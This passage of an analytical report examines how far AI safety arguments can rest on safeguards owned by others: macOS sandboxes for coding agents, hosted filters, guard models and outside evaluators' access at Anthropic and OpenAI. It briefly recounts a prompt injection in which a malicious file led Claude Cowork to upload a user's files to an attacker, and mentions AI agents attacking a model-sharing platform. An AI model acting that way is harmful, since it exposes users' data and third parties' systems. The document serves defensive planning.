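The alternative is to complete all seven steps now and keep the virtual machine ready. If that takes half a day of maintenance a month, it costs $4,800 a year. The main benefit is avoiding eight and a half days without the agent after a sudden withdrawal, which is worth $17,000 if each developer loses $400 of work a day. At a 5% yearly risk of withdrawal, the expected benefit is only $850 a year, and the risk would have to be about 28% for the maintenance to pay for itself. The benefit would be much larger for a team whose agent runs a service that can't stop for a week.

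### When the simpler dependency is better

Anthropic's experience with its own products is a strong argument against building too much in-house. The standard components, such as virtualisation software and seccomp, held up well, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed. The proxy let Claude Cowork contact Anthropic's servers, which it needed to do. A malicious file supplied an attacker's account key and got Claude to upload the user's files to that account through this connection. Anthropic then had to add another proxy that accepts only the session's own credentials.

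A control that a team maintains itself can also stop working sooner than a vendor's. The bare profile in *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)* needed new permissions after a macOS update. A vendor with thousands of users will probably hear about such a problem within hours and fix it for everyone, whereas a small team has to find the cause on its own. Magpie's red banner depends on the name of one Claude Code option, so if Anthropic renamed the option, the banner would silently stop appearing.

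Guard models become less effective over time because attackers change their methods. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful requests disguised as pictures made of letters. The owner of a hosted filter may improve it against such attacks without any work by its customers, but a downloaded guard will keep making the same mistakes until someone replaces it.

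A second implementation of a control can be a weakness if the system switches to it automatically. Anyone who can make the main control fail can then force a switch to the substitute, which has probably had less testing. The team should either test both to the same standard or require a person to approve the switch.

A small website that screens comments is usually better off with a free hosted filter under a dated name, and a rule that holds comments for review if the filter stops responding. The site can replace the filter in a few days, and the delay does little harm. The same approach suits a team with nobody to maintain a guard model, or one whose control depends on a feature that the owner needs for its own products. Running a separate control makes more sense for researchers who need comparable scores for years, or for a company that would take months to replace a hosted filter and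 can't safely stop the AI system in the meantime.

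## How much weight can a safety argument put on someone else's safeguard?

A safety case usually supports a broad claim, such as "this coding agent is safe to use on our laptops", with narrower, testable ones, such as "the agent cannot alter files outside its workspace". A team that runs Codex on Macs could gather good evidence for the narrower claim in an afternoon by having the agent try to write in forbidden folders and recording that every attempt fails. But the tests cover only the version of macOS and the settings in use that afternoon, while the claim as worded applies to any version and any settings, at any time.

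### The assumptions behind "cannot"

The claim holds only if all of these assumptions do:

| Subject | Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The sandbox's rules block the same actions on every Mac in the team | A macOS update changes what a rule means |
| Settings | The agent always runs inside the sandbox | A developer approves a command outside it |
| Coverage | The agent can change files only through commands and its own edits | The agent uses a connected app to edit a document in cloud storage |
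| Definition | "Workspace" means the project folder | Codex also lets commands write to temporary folders |
| People | Nobody runs the agent's work outside the sandbox | A developer runs the agent's build script in an ordinary terminal |
| Owner | Apple keeps `sandbox-exec` and its profile language as they are | Apple removes or restricts either |

The team can check most of these today, but it can't check what Apple will do next year. Apple has made no citable promise about the sandbox.

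The assumption about people is easy to miss because the claim can be false even when the sandbox works perfectly. For example, the sandbox lets the agent edit a build script inside the project. If a developer later runs that script in an ordinary terminal, the script can change any file the developer can.

### A claim with an expiry date

An invented team could rewrite the claim like this:

| Part | Wording |
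|---|---|
| Claim | In our tests on 1 December 2026, the agent's commands and edits could not change files outside the project folder and temporary folders. |
| Scope | Company Macs with macOS 27.2, the Codex version we tested, and managed settings that keep the agent in the sandbox. Connected apps are off. The claim doesn't cover anything a person runs later. |
| Expiry | 12 February 2027 |
| Events that force a review | A new version of macOS or Codex, a change in settings, a failed start-up check, a notice from Apple about the sandbox, or a report that an agent has escaped |
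| If the sandbox stops working | The agent stops until we have tested a substitute. |

To choose the expiry date, the team can decide how large a chance of an unnoticed change it will accept. If that chance is *q* and the yearly rate of such changes is λ, the claim can last *t* years:

*t* = −ln(1 − *q*) / λ

With a 1% chance and a rate of 5% a year, *t* is 0.2 years, or 73 days, so a period that starts on 1 December ends on 12 February. If silent changes double the rate, the period falls to 37 days. The rate is a guess, so the expiry date is rough too. The review events should catch most changes sooner, and the expiry date is mainly for changes that nobody announces.

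The team should also claim less protection than its tests suggest. Suppose the agent would damage outside files 10 times a year without a sandbox, and the sandbox blocks 99% of these incidents, leaving 0.1 a year. But on the earlier figures, an agent that kept running after a withdrawal would also be unprotected for an average of 6.5 days a year.

| Situation | Expected incidents per year |
|---|---|
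| Apple never withdraws the sandbox | 0.10 |
| Apple may withdraw it, and the agent carries on without it | 0.28 |
| The same, with a sandbox that misses a tenth as many attempts | 0.19 |
| The original sandbox, but the agent stops when it fails | 0.10 |

In this example, stopping the agent when the sandbox fails prevents more damage than making the sandbox ten times as effective.

### What AI companies have published

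AI companies' safety documents mention safeguards that depend on other parties, but usually in less detail than this. Developers publish system cards that describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, lists the agent's sandbox among the safeguards but includes no plan for losing the operating system features that the sandbox needs.

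The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied for most of 2025 required the company to document how models that needed stronger protection would meet its standard even on a partner's platform with different safeguards. This requirement covers the point when Anthropic starts relying on a partner's safeguards, but not what happens if the partner later drops one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change publicly and to check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. One company's decision to drop a safeguard could therefore lead another to weaken its own.

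Companies also cite tests by outsiders. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, these supplement the evaluations OpenAI runs under its own framework. If an outside tester lost access, OpenAI's formal conclusion would therefore probably stand, but a customer who trusted it because of the outside test would lose the main reason for that trust.

Part of the difficulty is that few of these documents make a claim precise enough for its assumptions to be listed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or disprove. She thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" them.

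Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, reviewed the report. They agreed, but thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or training, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

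If they are right, losing a safeguard in July would have changed that conclusion little. The loss would matter more with each stronger model, so a safety case should treat a new model as a reason for review even if every safeguard stays the same. That review can easily come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

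### Relying on a provider's built-in safeguards

An application developer is in a weaker position than a lab. Suppose a pharmacy builds a chatbot on a hosted model and relies on the provider's safeguards to stop the chatbot from recommending dangerous doses. The pharmacy can't inspect those safeguards, repair them or keep a copy.

A pharmacy that relies on an AI service's safeguards can test them. If it sends 300 dangerous requests and the service refuses them all, the true failure rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1%. But the pharmacy can't tell whether the model refused each request or a separate classifier blocked it. If the model alone would have refused 290 of them, withdrawing the classifier would raise the failure rate to about 3%. If the model alone would have refused only 150, the rate would rise to 50%. The test results would be the same in both cases, so they can't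 show how much protection would remain if the service withdrew one safeguard.

A pharmacy would have only the provider's published description, which may not help much. METR's three reviewers saw a private version of Anthropic's report with examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 reports that seeing it led them to think the monitoring was weaker than they would have expected from the public version.

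The provider also decides which harms to focus on. A classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks may do nothing about drug interactions. If the pharmacy finds a gap, it can report the problem and wait, or add its own filter. Its own filter is safer for harms specific to its product. The pharmacy can then count the provider's safeguards as a second layer, but only for the version it has tested.

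NIST's guidance supports planning for the loss of that layer. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to have contingency processes for failures in third-party data or AI systems they consider high-risk. A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests identifying where an organisation relies too heavily on third parties, then naming and testing fallbacks, which may involve people doing the work by hand. It also advises checking contracts for terms that would let a vendor end a critical service arbitrarily. The guidance is voluntary and sets no time limit for switching to the fallback.

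### Outside evaluators depend on access

A lab may argue that its models are safe partly because independent researchers have examined them. Those researchers need access to the lab's models, records and staff. This access is a safeguard that its owner, the lab, can withdraw, much like a sandbox or a filter.

Evaluators' access to a company is very hard to replace. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's AI agents attacked a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators who lose access can't test these.

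Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

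| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in set categories, and it decides what belongs in them | Normally leaves out customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees it hasn't pre-approved |
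| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI's general terms | A second assessment has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, for six weeks from early December | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | OpenAI's general terms | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

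The OpenAI pilots with Apollo and Transluce will end on schedule unless the parties agree to continue. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes plans for a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final. Anthropic works with METR under an enforceable contract but calls the arrangement voluntary, so the company can presumably leave when the contract allows. Both companies have signed a White House accord that commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but Anthropic could replace METR with a more agreeable evaluator and still meet that commitment.

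OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's promise.

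A company's formal power to redact does not reliably predict how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it, and Anthropic redacted nothing. Two weeks later came METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the set categories it had announced in October. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

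METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers knew how much they were relying on METR's judgment. Apollo Research has a similar right, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Like a deprecation notice for software, these rights don't stop a company from taking something away, but they make it hard to do so in secret.

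*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, so losing their goodwill would hurt its other research too. Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but an evaluator without that power can still be useful if it publishes what it finds, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.

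Evaluators' findings need an expiry date too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the assessment covered just one month. A company that cited the report in December would be relying on tests of models it had probably replaced.

### Three positions on reliance

The case for trusting a specialist owner rests on the owner's skill, which affects how well a feature works but not how long the owner keeps it. Apple's security engineers learn about attacks on millions of Macs, and a model provider sees attempted misuse across all its customers. A small team sees neither, so its own substitute may well be worse. Anthropic's trouble with the proxy it wrote itself also supports trusting the specialist.

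A stricter position counts only controls that the team can maintain. The team can then inspect every control it cites, and another company can't suddenly undermine the safety argument by changing its strategy. Gyges applies similar reasoning to evaluators. Taken literally, though, the stricter position excludes the processor and the operating system's kernel, which almost nobody can maintain alone. A more practical version would count controls whose dependencies the team could replace within a few days, such as a downloaded guard model on a rented server.

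The remaining option is to count outside safeguards for a limited time, as in the rewritten claim. The team gets credit for what its tests show without having to predict the owner's behaviour for years ahead. The main weakness is that people miss deadlines, as Kim found with retired models. Many teams would probably let an expiry date pass or renew it without testing anything. The date is more useful if the system stops automatically on that day. Even then, an owner may withdraw the feature earlier, as happened to users of Claude Fable 5 in June.

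If a system can safely stop, the best default is to count outside safeguards only for a limited time. If stopping would be dangerous, the team should rely only on controls it can maintain or replace quickly, because it would have to keep running the system unprotected if an owner withdrew a safeguard. Trusting the owner without a time limit makes sense mainly when the possible damage is small.

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish:

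| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Do outside controls leave systems unprotected for longer than home-built ones? | Records of unprotected days for both kinds, including controls that never failed |
| Do customers notice a loss quickly? | Planned outages, like those Docker scheduled, with a count of who responds within a day |
| Can customers detect a weakened safeguard through testing? | A trial in which a provider weakens a filter for volunteers at a time they don't know |
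| Do owners describe their safeguards accurately? | Comparisons of public and private safety reports by evaluators with access to both |

A team can compare a hosted filter with its own guard model by estimating how many days a year each would leave the system unprotected. With the earlier figures, the hosted filter averages 6.5 days. If the team's guard model fails open twice a year and each repair takes four days, the total is eight days, so the hosted filter is better. Cutting each repair to one day would reduce that total to two days and make the team's own guard the better choice.
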